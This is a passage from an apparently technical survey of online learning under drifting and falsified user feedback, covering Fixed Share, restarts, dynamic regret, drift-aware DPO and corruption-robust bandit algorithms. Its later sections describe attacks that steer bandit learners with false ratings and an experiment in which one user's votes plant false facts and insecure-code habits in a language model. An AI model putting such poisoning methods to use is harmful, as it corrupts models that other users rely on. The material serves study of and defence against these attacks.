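- The path length P, the total distance the comparator moves, $\sum_{t\ge2}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|$.
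- The variation budget V, a limit on the total change in the losses, $\sum_{t\ge2}\max_x|f_t(x)-f_{t-1}(x)|$, where $f_t(x)$ is the average loss of choice x in round t, without the noise in individual ratings.

The names vary between papers, and some authors use "variation budget" for a limit on path length.

To compare the three, suppose the provider sets the length of its answers on a scale from 0 (brief) to 1 (detailed). Users have an ideal length, and the loss is normally the distance between that ideal and the provider's setting.

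| What happens over 10,000 rounds | Switches | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The ideal slides evenly from 0 to 1 | 9,999 | 1 | 1 |
| The ideal stays at 0, but users grade every length 0.2 more harshly in alternate rounds | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| The ideal flips between 0 and 1 every round, but the loss is only 0.01 times the distance | 9,999 | 9,999 | 100 |

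Each measure can be very large even when the problem is easy. In the third row, the provider can leave the dial at 0 forever. In the last row, leaving it at 0.5 gives a total loss of only 50.

Early work on dueling bandits with drifting preferences counted every change in the table of win probabilities. *ANACONDA* (2022) criticises this approach as too pessimistic. For example, a change in how often detailed answers beat friendly ones is harmless if brief answers beat both before and after.

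### Fixed Share

Fixed Share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, repairs Hedge by never letting an option's probability get too close to zero. In each round, the learner

1. makes the usual Hedge update, which gives $v_{t+1}(i)\propto p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$;
2. gives a small share α of the probability equally to all the options, so that $p_{t+1}(i)=(1-\alpha)\,v_{t+1}(i)+\alpha/N$.

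The proof of Hedge's bound also works here, with one change. For whichever option $u_t$ the comparator uses in round t, Hoeffding's lemma and the update in step 1 give

$$\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)-\ell_t(u_t)\;\le\;\frac1\eta\ln\frac{v_{t+1}(u_t)}{p_t(u_t)}+\frac\eta8 .$$

Over the T rounds, most of the logarithms cancel. The first round contributes ln N. While the comparator stays with one option, step 2 keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of that option's probability, which leaves ln(1/(1 − α)) per round. When the comparator switches, its new option has a probability of at least α/N, which leaves at most ln(N/α). The regret against any comparator with S stretches is therefore at most

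$$\frac1\eta\Big[S\ln N+(S-1)\ln\frac1\alpha+(T-S)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\Big]+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With α = (S − 1)/(T − 1) and the best η, the regret bound is of order √(ST ln(NT/S)). A learner can't improve much on this rate, because if the losses in each of S equal stretches are set by fresh coin tosses, Hedge's lower bound applies to each stretch separately, and these lower bounds add up to about √(½ST ln N).

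In the opening example, S = 2, α is about 0.0001, η is about 0.096 and the bound is 241. When tastes reverse, the detailed style still has a probability of about 0.0005, and it returns to even odds after about 71 rounds, compared with 5,000 for Hedge. Total dynamic regret is about 85.

The share α causes a steady loss while preferences are stable. With α = 0.01, the provider would always give the worse style about 5% of the probability and lose about 500 over the 10,000 rounds. The provider also needs a rough idea of S to choose α well. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) notes the same requirement for a version of Exp3, which achieves dynamic regret of order √(SNT) with bandit feedback if the learner tunes it to the number of changes.

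### Restarting

A cruder remedy is for the provider to split the T rounds into blocks of B rounds and restart Hedge from scratch in each block.

The regret against the best style in each round has two parts. First, Hedge has regret of order √B against the best fixed style in each block, and there are T/B blocks, so this part is of order T/√B. Second, the best fixed style in a block may not be the best in every round. If the losses change by a total of v within a block, the loss of the style that is best in the first round can rise by at most v and another style's can fall by at most v, so the first style is never worse than the best by more than 2v. The difference is therefore at most 2vB over a block and at most 2VB over all the blocks.

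Ignoring constants, T/√B and VB are equal at

$$B=(T/V)^{2/3},\qquad\text{which gives dynamic regret of order } V^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

For T = 10,000 and V = 10, the best block length B is 100 rounds, which makes T/√B and VB both 1,000. Blocks of 25 rounds give Hedge too little time to learn, so T/√B rises to 2,000. If the blocks last 400 rounds, VB rises to 4,000 because the ratings are out of date.

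This calculation matters when the ratings are noisy. If every rating were exact, the provider could play the style that was best in the previous round, and by the same argument as above, its total regret would be at most 2V + 1, or 21 in this example. With noisy ratings, the style that rated best in the last round was often just lucky, so the provider has to average over many rounds to find out which style is better.

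The rate can't be improved when the noise is large. Suppose that in each block of B rounds, one randomly chosen style has an average loss 1/√B lower than the others. This gap is too small to detect reliably within the block, so the learner loses about √B per block and T/√B overall. The average losses change by about 1/√B per block, so V is about T/B^(3/2). Solving for B gives (T/V)^(2/3) again, and the regret is V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

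In *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use restarts to set prices when demand shifts. They credit a 2015 paper by Besbes, Gur and Zeevi with showing that a method for adversarial losses can handle a drifting environment if it restarts regularly. For pairwise preferences, Saha and Gupta (2021) obtain regret bounds of order √(SNT) and V^(1/3)N^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*. S counts only "effective" switches in the preferences, and V measures their continuous change.

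Restarts on a fixed schedule handle abrupt switches badly. A switch in the middle of a block of length B can add a loss of order B, so the bound for S stretches is T/√B + SB, which is of order S^(1/3)T^(2/3) for the best choice of B. Fixed Share, which doesn't use blocks, has a better rate of √(ST).

### Gradient descent and path length

When the provider chooses a number from a range instead of an option from a list, it can use online gradient descent. After each round, it changes the number by η times the slope of the loss, in the direction that reduces the loss, and stops at the end of the range if the step would go past it.

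Suppose that the slope is never more than 1 and the dial runs from 0 to 1. One step changes the squared distance to the comparator's position $u_t$ as follows:

$$(x_{t+1}-u_t)^2\;\le\;(x_t-u_t)^2-2\eta\big[f_t(x_t)-f_t(u_t)\big]+\eta^2 .$$

Solve this for the regret in the bracket and add up the rounds. If the comparator stands still, the squared distances cancel except for the first and last. If it moves, each move of size d can increase the squared distance by at most 2d, because distances on the dial are at most 1. The result is

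$$R_T(u_1,\dots,u_T)\;\le\;\frac{1+2P}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2},\qquad\text{or }\sqrt{(1+2P)\,T}\text{ at }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{1+2P}{T}}.$$

No algorithm can improve on the order √((1 + P)T) for general convex losses.

The best η depends on P because η limits how fast the dial can move. At η = 0.01, the dial needs at least 100 rounds to move from one end to the other. Over 10,000 rounds, this η is best for a fixed target and gives a regret bound of 100. If the target crosses the dial nine times (P = 9), the bound at η = 0.01 rises to 1,000, while the best η, about 0.044, gives 436. But if a provider uses 0.044 when the target is fixed, the bound is 229 instead of 100 because the dial keeps reacting to noise.

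### When nobody knows how much will change

A provider can seldom predict how much tastes will drift. One solution is to run copies of gradient descent with different learning rates and combine them with exponential weights. In 2018, Lijun Zhang, Shiyin Lu and Zhi-Hua Zhou used this method to obtain regret of order √((1 + P)T) without knowing P.

On the dial, eight copies with η = 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1.28 are enough for 10,000 rounds, since one of them is always within a factor of two of the best η. The provider uses the weighted average of the eight settings. If Hedge sets the weights, this adds at most √(½T ln 8), about 102, to the regret. For P = 9, the total bound is about 540, compared with 436 for a provider that knows P. The method requires full information, because the provider has to know what each copy would have lost.

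A second approach requires low regret on every time interval. Adaptive regret is the largest regret against a fixed option over any interval up to a given length. In the opening example, Hedge's external regret over all rounds is 0.5, but its regret over the second half is about 4,971. Amit Daniely, Alon Gonen and Shai Shalev-Shwartz (2015) call a learner strongly adaptive if its regret on every interval is within logarithmic factors of what a learner built for that interval alone would have.

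One way to keep regret low over any interval is to run learners on a timetable. Some run for 1 round each, others for 2, others for 4, and so on, and a master algorithm weights the active ones. With 10,000 rounds, at most 14 are active at once. When tastes change, a new learner starts soon afterwards, uninfluenced by old ratings. Any interval can be split into lifetimes from this timetable, with at most two of each length. If a learner's regret grows like the square root of its lifetime, the total over the interval is at most about seven times the square root of the interval's length.

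Low adaptive regret implies low regret on the other measures, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Liu and colleagues show that a learner with regret of order √B on every interval of up to B rounds has switching regret of order √(ST) if B = T/S. This also gives bounds in terms of V and P, because any slowly changing sequence is close to one with few switches.

### Detecting change with bandit feedback

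If brief answers have been best for months, a good bandit algorithm rarely shows detailed ones, so it can take a long time to detect an improvement in them. Daniely and colleagues prove that strongly adaptive guarantees are impossible with bandit feedback.

*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* credits papers from 2018 and 2019 with the first bandit algorithms that have optimal dynamic regret without knowing the number of changes. In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo generalised the idea in an algorithm called MASTER, which adds change detection to an existing algorithm for stable ratings. The existing algorithm must produce an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, as UCB1 does.

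MASTER works in blocks of doubling length. Within a block, it runs one long copy of the base algorithm and interrupts it at random with shorter, fresh copies. In a block of 8,192 rounds, for example, a copy that lasts 64 rounds has 128 possible starting times and starts at each with probability √(64/8,192), or about 9%, so about 11 of these copies run. Each has regret of order √64 = 8, so together they add about 90, which is the square root of the block's length. The copies of each other length add about the same total, so the shorter copies raise the regret only by a logarithmic factor.

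Two tests then look for change:

- If a fresh copy earns clearly more than the optimistic estimates allowed, some neglected style has improved.
- If the rewards the learner receives fall clearly below the optimistic estimates, the favoured style has become worse.

When either test fires, MASTER restarts from scratch. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on N, its regret is of order √(ST) or V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller. The algorithm does not need S or V as inputs. Small changes may never trigger a test, but they add little regret.

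The bandit algorithms with optimal regret under unknown change don't carry over easily to continuous choices because, according to Liu and colleagues, they depend on having a finite list of options. For continuous choices, Liu and colleagues use bandit-over-bandit, in which Exp3 learns which interval length works best. Over T rounds, this adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret for strongly convex losses and T^(5/6) for other convex losses. For 10,000 rounds, these are about 1,000 and 2,150, ignoring constants. Yang and colleagues choose among restart schedules in much the same way. It is still an open problem whether a learner can reach the best rate for continuous choices without knowing the amount of change.

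### Recent bounds for continuous choices

Liu and colleagues study a learner that picks a point in d dimensions and sees only a noisy loss at that point. Their first algorithm estimates the slope by trying a random point at a small distance h from its current choice. Reducing h lowers the estimate's bias but makes it noisier. The algorithm then combines learners with different lifetimes and learning rates. Over T rounds divided into S stretches, its switching regret is of order d√(ST) for strongly convex losses and √d S^(1/4)T^(3/4) for other convex losses. With d = 1, S = 10 and T = 10,000, these expressions equal about 316 and 1,780.

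The second algorithm reduces the regret bound for the general convex case to order √(ST), though with a factor of d^(5/2). It uses exponential weights over a grid of points and keeps every probability above a minimum, as Fixed Share does. But each round involves an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve in reasonable time.

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the smaller of order d√(ST) and d^(2/3)V^(1/3)T^(2/3), even for strongly convex losses. Their first algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors if it knows S and V. The upper and lower bounds for path length P still differ. With d = 1, P = 9 and T = 10,000, the lower bound is about 600 and the upper bound is about 970, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

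Yu and Zhao obtain dynamic regret of order √((1 + P)(1 + P + Q)) for a learner that sees the gradients of smooth losses. Here Q is the total squared change in the gradients between rounds. For P = 9, Q = 100 and T = 10,000, this is about 33, while √((1 + P)T) is about 316. Their algorithm adds a penalty on each move away from the previous choice. In the proof, this penalty produces a negative term that cancels the change in gradients caused by the learner's own movement. Zhao and colleagues extend such bounds to unlimited sets of choices and count the change in gradients only along the comparator's path.

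These bounds are less useful when each round is a single user's rating. Gradients from different users differ by chance, so Q grows in proportion to T even if average tastes stay constant. Averaging many users' ratings in each round would shrink Q.

### How much the learner must be allowed to move

A provider may be unable to change its product as often as it likes. In *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, Patel (2026) gives the learner a budget M for the total distance it may move over T rounds and asks when it can still follow a moving target.

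Suppose the ideal dial setting is 0 for 1,000 rounds, then 1 for 1,000 rounds, and so on for ten blocks, so that P = 9. The provider knows this schedule in advance. The ten blocks form five neighbouring pairs, and within each pair, each round of the first block can be matched with a round of the second. If the dial is at x in the first of two matched rounds and at y in the second, the losses are x and 1 − y, which add up to at least 1 minus the distance the dial moved in between. If the dial moves by m during a pair of blocks, the loss over that pair is therefore at least 1,000(1 − m). The total loss over the five pairs is at least 1,000(5 − M). With M = 2, the provider loses at least 3,000, whereas with M = 9 it could lose nothing.

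In general, Patel proves that if M is below some constant fraction of P, there is a sequence on which regret is linear in T. In the other direction, gradient descent with η = M/T never exceeds the budget, and its regret on the dial is at most

$$\frac{(1+2P)\,T}{2M}+\frac M2 .$$

The bound is sublinear if M grows faster than 1 + P but slower than T. For P = 9 and M = 100, it is 1,000. With M = 9, it guarantees nothing, because a learner that doesn't know the schedule wastes some of its movement. Nobody knows the best possible rate for budgets above the threshold.

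The budget a learner needs depends on how the target moves as well as on the length of its path. A target that moves at random in small steps can travel a long path while staying near its starting point, so a learner that hardly moves can do well. The hard targets are those that repeatedly cross the whole range.

In Patel's simulations with P = √T, a learner whose budget was a quarter of P averaged a regret of about 0.5 per round for every T from 250 to 8,000. Without a budget, the average fell from 0.060 to 0.011 as T increased over the same range. On five real daily series, including the S&P 500, Bitcoin and New York temperatures, regret was high when M was far below P and dropped when M was near P.

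The KL penalty in RLHF instead limits how far the model may be from the reference policy at any time, but not how often the model may move back and forth within that distance.

### Language models trained on old preferences

According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), standard RLHF makes a single pass over a fixed set of preferences and must be rerun in full to take in later changes. The survey describes continual alignment as a balance between fitting current preferences and staying close to earlier aligned models. Staying very close to the earlier models protects behaviour that developers have already checked, but it slows the response when preferences really have changed.

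*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) to drifting preferences. DPO fits a language model directly to raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model, by using the formula for the KL-penalised optimum to express rewards in terms of the model's own probabilities. The adapted version, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss on a comparison from time t by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the present and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps.

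One theorem bounds the gap in expected reward at the present time between the trained policy and the best penalised policy. The bound is of order d√P/n^(1/4), where d is the number of parameters, P is a limit on the drift of the optimal parameters, and n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods achieve 1/√n when preferences are fixed. To halve the bound, a provider therefore needs 16 times as many comparisons when preferences drift, compared with 4 times as many when they are fixed. The theorem covers a simple class of policies and requires a known limit on the drift and enough data at every time step.

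Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat, using artificial preference drift over 100 time steps. They measured how often the trained model ranked two answers in line with the newest preferences. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Source of drift | Result |
|---|---|
| Opinions shift gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% for NS-DPO, about 55% for methods that ignore time |
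| One reward model supplies the labels, then another takes over at step 51, 66 or 81 | Gap of up to 20 points when the change is late and affects most comparisons |
| Labels move gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | NS-DPO ahead by more than 10 points |
| No drift | Same accuracy as DPO |

In the test with national opinions, adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the drift for itself made no significant difference. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a similar discount within one conversation, where a user's later messages can overturn earlier ones, and justifies it with a dynamic regret argument.

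### Telling drift from noise

In those tests, the newest labels were correct by construction. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied how real people's answers change. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the choice was hard.

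Some of this was probably noise, since the figure includes changes within a single session. But models fitted to different sessions from the same person also agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Prediction errors were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent ones. For the least consistent group, a model trained on one session generally became less accurate on later questions.

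If people's answers change because they have thought further and changed their minds, the provider should discount their old answers. If the answers vary because people were tired or careless, it should average over all of them. With γ = 0.95 and 100 equally noisy time steps, a discounted average is about as precise as a plain average of 39 steps, so its standard error is about 60% larger than that of a plain average of all 100. Keswani and colleagues found that they often couldn't tell from a person's choices alone which explanation was right. Participants who came to rely on fewer features of the patients may have formed clearer views, or may just have been saving effort.

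A rating can also change because the user has learned more about the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a deployment in which participants frequently revised their ratings after acting on a model's response, especially for accuracy and relevance. Their tastes may not have changed. The first rating was a poor measure of the loss, and Fixed Share, restarts and discounting can't correct for that because they treat each rating as the true loss when it arrives.

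## Falsified feedback: corruption budgets and a vote-poisoning experiment

People can also falsify feedback. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) starts from the example of click fraud, in which bots imitate people looking at advertisements. A bot might repeatedly search for terms that bring up a certain ad and never click on it, so that the ad looks unpopular and a competitor's ad replaces it. A provider that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes is vulnerable to the same manipulation.

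In their model, most ratings are honest draws from a stable population, and an adversary alters the rest before the learner sees them. Write $\ell_t(i)$ for the true loss of option i in round t and $\tilde\ell_t(i)$ for the reported loss. The corruption budget is

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\big|\tilde\ell_t(i)-\ell_t(i)\big|.$$

Changing a loss from 0 to 1 uses 1 unit of the corruption budget C. An attacker with C = 100 can make that change in 100 rounds, or shift the ratings by 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds.

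### What false ratings cost an adversarial algorithm

The bounds for Hedge and Exp3 hold for the reported losses even if an attacker made some of them up, but the provider cares about the true ones. For any fixed option i,

$$\sum_t\Big[\sum_j p_t(j)\,\ell_t(j)-\ell_t(i)\Big]=\sum_t\Big[\sum_j p_t(j)\,\tilde\ell_t(j)-\tilde\ell_t(i)\Big]+\sum_t\sum_j p_t(j)\big[\ell_t(j)-\tilde\ell_t(j)\big]+\sum_t\big[\tilde\ell_t(i)-\ell_t(i)\big]$$

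$$\le\;\tilde R_T+C+C,$$

where $\tilde R_T$ is the regret on the reported losses. Each of the last two sums is at most C, because neither the change to one option nor an average of the changes can exceed the largest change in that round. The regret on the true losses is therefore at most $\tilde R_T+2C$.

In the example with ten styles and 10,000 rounds, suppose an attacker reverses the ratings in 100 rounds. Hedge's bound rises from 107 to 307, which is about 0.03 per round, and Exp3's bound on expected regret rises from 679 to 879. The provider doesn't need to know C or change the algorithm. As long as C is no larger than √T, the order of the bound stays the same.

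No algorithm can avoid regret proportional to C. Lykouris and colleagues show this with two styles, one that always satisfies users and one that never does. If the attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess, and its expected regret over those rounds is C/2.

### Learners that soon stop exploring

Algorithms built for stationary ratings have regret of order ln T instead of √T when every rating is honest, but a few false ratings can make their regret much larger.

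Active arm elimination, for instance, shows the styles in turn and permanently discards a style once its average loss is clearly higher than another's. Suppose the brief style has a true loss of 0.3 and the detailed style 0.5, but an attacker starts by reporting a loss of 1 for every brief answer and 0 for every detailed one. If the margin of error after n ratings is √(ln T/n) for each style, then with T = 10,000 the algorithm discards the brief style after 37 ratings of each. The attacker has used a budget of at most 74 and can now stop. The provider serves detailed answers for the remaining 9,926 rounds, and its regret is about 1,990. With the same false ratings, Exp3's expected regret would be at most 167 + 148 = 315.

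UCB1 and ε-greedy never discard a style for good. ε-greedy shows the style with the best average so far, except in a shrinking share of rounds when it picks one at random. But *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attacker can steer both ε-greedy and a version of UCB. The attacker sees each choice and each honest rating, and can alter the rating before the learner receives it. The attacker chooses an inferior option as the target and leaves its ratings alone. Whenever the learner tries another option, the attacker lowers that option's rating just enough to keep its average clearly below the target's.

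The attacker can lower the other options' ratings with few changes because the learner is efficient. An algorithm with logarithmic regret tries an option that looks inferior only about ln T times, and the attacker has to act only on those occasions. The learner therefore chooses the target in all but about ln T rounds, and the attacker's total alteration is also of order ln T. If the attacker raised the target's ratings instead, it would have to alter nearly every rating, because the learner would choose the target in almost every round.

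Jun and colleagues' theorem for UCB limits how often the learner shows a style other than the target. With ten styles, ratings about as noisy as coin tosses and an attacker who keeps the other styles half a point below the target, the limit is about 764 times in 10,000 rounds and about 1,140 times in a million. The attacker doesn't need to know the true averages. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total alteration to order √(ln T) and proves that this is close to the least possible.

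In Jun and colleagues' model, the attacker may report any number. A system that accepts only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is somewhat harder to steer. If everyone hates the target style, the attacker can vote the other styles down to make them look equally bad, but no worse.

### Seeing the answer before falsifying the rating

Exp3 is also vulnerable to Jun and colleagues' attacker. They point out that an attacker who knows the true averages can steer any learner that has sublinear regret, while changing the feedback by a total amount that is also sublinear.

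Suppose Exp3 chooses between the brief and detailed styles above, and the attacker adds 0.4 to the loss of every brief answer that the provider shows. The reported losses are then 0.7 for brief and 0.5 for detailed. Exp3's regret on the reported losses is at most 167, so the provider shows the brief style at most about 830 times on average, and the attacker's changes total at most about 333. The provider shows the detailed style, which is actually worse, at least 9,160 times, for a true regret of more than 1,830.

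This doesn't contradict the 2C argument, because C counts the largest change in each round, including changes to ratings that the learner never receives. The attacker would have altered a brief rating in any of the 10,000 rounds, so C is 4,000. Jun and colleagues count only the changes that the attacker makes. Lykouris and colleagues instead assume that the attacker commits to its changes before the learner draws an option, so it has to use part of its budget on ratings the learner never receives.

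The right assumption depends on the attacker's position. Someone who has broken into the system that collects ratings can wait for each answer and alter any vote. Someone with a few fake accounts also sees each answer before voting, but can falsify ratings only in the rounds when one of those accounts is the user. C is then at most the number of such rounds, and the 2C bound limits the damage.

### Repairing the stationary algorithms

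Lykouris and colleagues asked whether a learner's regret could stay logarithmic when ratings are honest and increase gradually as C grows. If the provider knows C, it can widen the margin of error by C/n after n ratings, so that C units of corruption cannot make it eliminate the best style. But the wider margin makes it explore longer than necessary when nobody cheats.

Their main algorithm doesn't need C as an input. It runs about log₂ T copies of active arm elimination and uses copy k in a round with probability about $2^{-k}$. With C = 100, the seventh copy runs in about one round in 128 and encounters less than one unit of corruption on average, so it behaves almost as if there were no false ratings. When a copy discards a style, all the copies that run more often must discard it too. If false ratings had already led those copies to discard the best style, they eventually have no styles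 left, and the provider falls back on the copy that runs less often. Until the seventh copy discards an inferior style, the provider may show that style about 128 times as often as the copy does. This is why C multiplies the usual 1/Δ terms in the regret bound.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced the effect of corruption on the regret bound to an additive term. Its algorithm, BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), works in epochs of increasing length. It estimates each style's gap Δ from the ratings of the preceding epoch, then shows the style a number of times proportional to 1/Δ². A style that looks bad still appears occasionally, so its estimate can recover from false ratings. In the proof, the influence of an epoch's false ratings shrinks by a factor of eight with each later epoch.

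The additive term comes from the epoch lengths. Because BARBAR picks styles at random within an epoch, C₀ units of corruption in an epoch of n rounds shift an estimated average by at most about 2C₀/n. The next epoch can be up to 4N times as long, so acting on that error can add regret of order NC₀. Over all epochs, this adds up to order NC. Gupta and colleagues also construct a case in which BARBAR's regret is of that order.

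BARBAR is a theoretical algorithm. With the constants from its proof, ten styles and 95% confidence, its first epoch would last about 102,000 rounds, so a provider with only 10,000 rounds would show every style equally often throughout.

Zimmert and Seldin handled corruption without changing their algorithm, Tsallis-INF. In its self-bounding argument, corruption weakens the lower bound on regret by at most 2C, and the rest of the proof still holds. If S is the sum of (ln T)/Δᵢ over the inferior styles, the regret on the reported ratings is of order S + √(CS). *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) tightens this bound.

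The last column of the table gives the value of each bound when T = 10,000, C = 100 and nine of ten styles are 0.1 worse than the best, which makes S about 829. These values leave out constants and additional logarithmic factors, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Result | Order of the regret bound | Must the learner know C? | Losses on which the bound holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
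| Lykouris and colleagues | Σ (NC + ln T)/Δᵢ | No | Reported | 91,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | NC + S | No | True | 1,800 |
| Zimmert and Seldin | S + √(CS) | No | Reported | 1,100 |

Adding 2C turns a bound on reported losses into one on true losses. This raises Tsallis-INF's figure to about 1,300, and its corruption term still has no factor of N. However, its guarantee covers only pseudo-regret, an average over runs, while BARBAR's holds with high probability. The √C rate depends on this weaker measure. Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on stationary ratings will, in some cases, have actual regret of order C with constant probability, even on the reported losses.

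True regret is the right measure when the altered ratings are fake, since a fraudulent thumbs-up does not come from a satisfied user. But Lykouris and colleagues also count harmless disturbances as corruption, such as building work next door that makes a restaurant less pleasant for a few weeks. The diners' complaints are then sincere, and a recommendation system should take them into account while the work lasts, so regret on the reported losses is more suitable.

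### False votes in comparisons

Tsallis-INF's robustness extends to dueling bandits. Saha and Gaillard prove that if honest preferences are fixed and one style beats each of the others, corruption adds at most 2C to their algorithm's regret on the true preferences, where C counts changes to the outcomes of comparisons that involve the winning style. According to Saha and Gaillard, the best earlier bound, by Agarwal and colleagues (2021), contained a term of order N²C/Δ. With N = 10 styles and a gap of Δ = 0.1, that term is on the order of 1,000C, so ten false votes raise it to about 10,000, and the bound then guarantees nothing over 10,000 rounds.

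In simulations, Saha and Gaillard flipped 20% or 40% of the votes at random. Every algorithm did worse than with honest votes, and theirs did best. Random flips are a mild test. Flipping 40% of votes pulls all win rates towards one half, shrinking an advantage of 0.1 to 0.02, but the better style still wins more often. An attacker who aimed the same number of false votes at one style could reverse the ranking.

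Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a setting closer to a language model, with changing prompts and a potentially huge number of answers. They assume that the reward of an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner has to find the weights. The adversary sees both answers and the honest vote before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C votes. If the learner knows C, their algorithm has regret of order

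$$\frac{d\sqrt T+dC}{\kappa},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The constant κ is a lower limit on the slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for every such curve.

The algorithm gives less weight to votes on comparisons where its estimate is uncertain. A vote on an unfamiliar kind of comparison moves the estimated weights the most, so a false vote does the most damage there. The algorithm caps each vote's influence at a level proportional to √d/C, so all C false votes together can shift the estimate by at most order √d, about as much as ordinary noise does.

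Under the Bradley-Terry model, if rewards range from −3 to 3, κ is at most about 0.0025, which multiplies the bound by 400 or more. Di and colleagues have a second algorithm for this model that removes κ from the √T term. κ remains in the corruption term because the adversary can concentrate its flips on comparisons between options with very different rewards, where the curve is flattest.

When C is unknown, the provider has to choose how many false votes to tolerate. The guarantee holds only up to that number, which replaces C in the bound. A tolerance of √T leaves the order of the bound unchanged, but the share of false votes it allows shrinks as T grows, from 1% of 10,000 votes to 0.1% of a million. Di and colleagues cite a proof by He and colleagues (2022) that against such an adversary, no learner that is nearly optimal on honest feedback can have sublinear regret when C is of order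 √T or more. Saha and Gaillard's bound avoids this limit because their C also counts changes to comparisons that the learner didn't make.

Users may give false feedback without malice because they are unsure what they want, and they may become more reliable with practice. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) models this unreliability as an error in how users perceive the difference between two answers. In round t, the error is at most a constant times $t^{\rho-1}$, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The learner chooses from a continuous d-dimensional range, and users' satisfaction has a single peak.

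Cheng and colleagues prove that when errors fade as $t^{\rho-1}$, regret is still at least of order d max(√T, T^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ, and they give an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. With ρ = 0.75, errors shrink to a tenth of their original size over 10,000 rounds, yet T^ρ is 1,000 while √T is 100. The T^ρ term arises, roughly, because an error can hide an equally large difference between two answers, and the errors sum to order T^ρ over T rounds. Earlier lower bounds for arbitrary corruption have the same order. Cheng and colleagues take this only as a hint that fading errors are no easier to handle, since the earlier results concern different sets of choices and different reward functions.

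### One user's votes and a language model

None of these theorems covers the training of a neural network. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), from a group at MIT and IBM Research, tests what false votes do to actual language models. It considers a single ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't write the answers or edit the training data, and so can only reinforce or discourage what the model itself produces. Providers have often regarded this kind of feedback as low-risk, partly because many honest users should outweigh one dishonest one, and partly because preference training supposedly changes a model's style more than its knowledge.

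Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, and the researchers checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. A standard training set had 2,000 examples, 10% from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preference data. The researchers trained the model with KTO, an objective that uses individual up and down votes and penalises departures from a reference model. They tried to plant false statements about invented creatures, false financial news, and a habit of writing code with a known security flaw.

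They then tested the model on ordinary questions. In some tests, the model chose between the original answer and the attacker's answer. In others, it answered freely, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the planted content.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invented creatures, multiple choice | 5% | 51–65%, depending on the version of the attack |
| Financial news, multiple choice | 34% | 81% |
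| Financial news, multiple choice, 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code, multiple choice | – | 53% |
| Insecure code, free answers | – | 60% |

The third row is the most troubling for a provider that counts on honest users to dilute false votes. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones mostly concern other things and so don't counteract them. They also cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples, whatever the size of the training set.

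Free answers about the invented creatures and the financial news were much harder to change. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has, such as a familiar coding shortcut, than to teach it a new fact. When an attacker could write training examples directly, the same 10% share led the model to give the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and 93% of free answers. The weak results for free answers therefore reflect what an ordinary user can do through votes, not a limit on what preference training can teach.

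Under DPO, Hillel and colleagues report smaller effects of 11% in multiple-choice tests, relative to the untrained model, and 5% in free answers. They call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51–65%. The DPO results still suggest that the weakness isn't specific to one training objective.

### How a small average regret can hide an overturned topic

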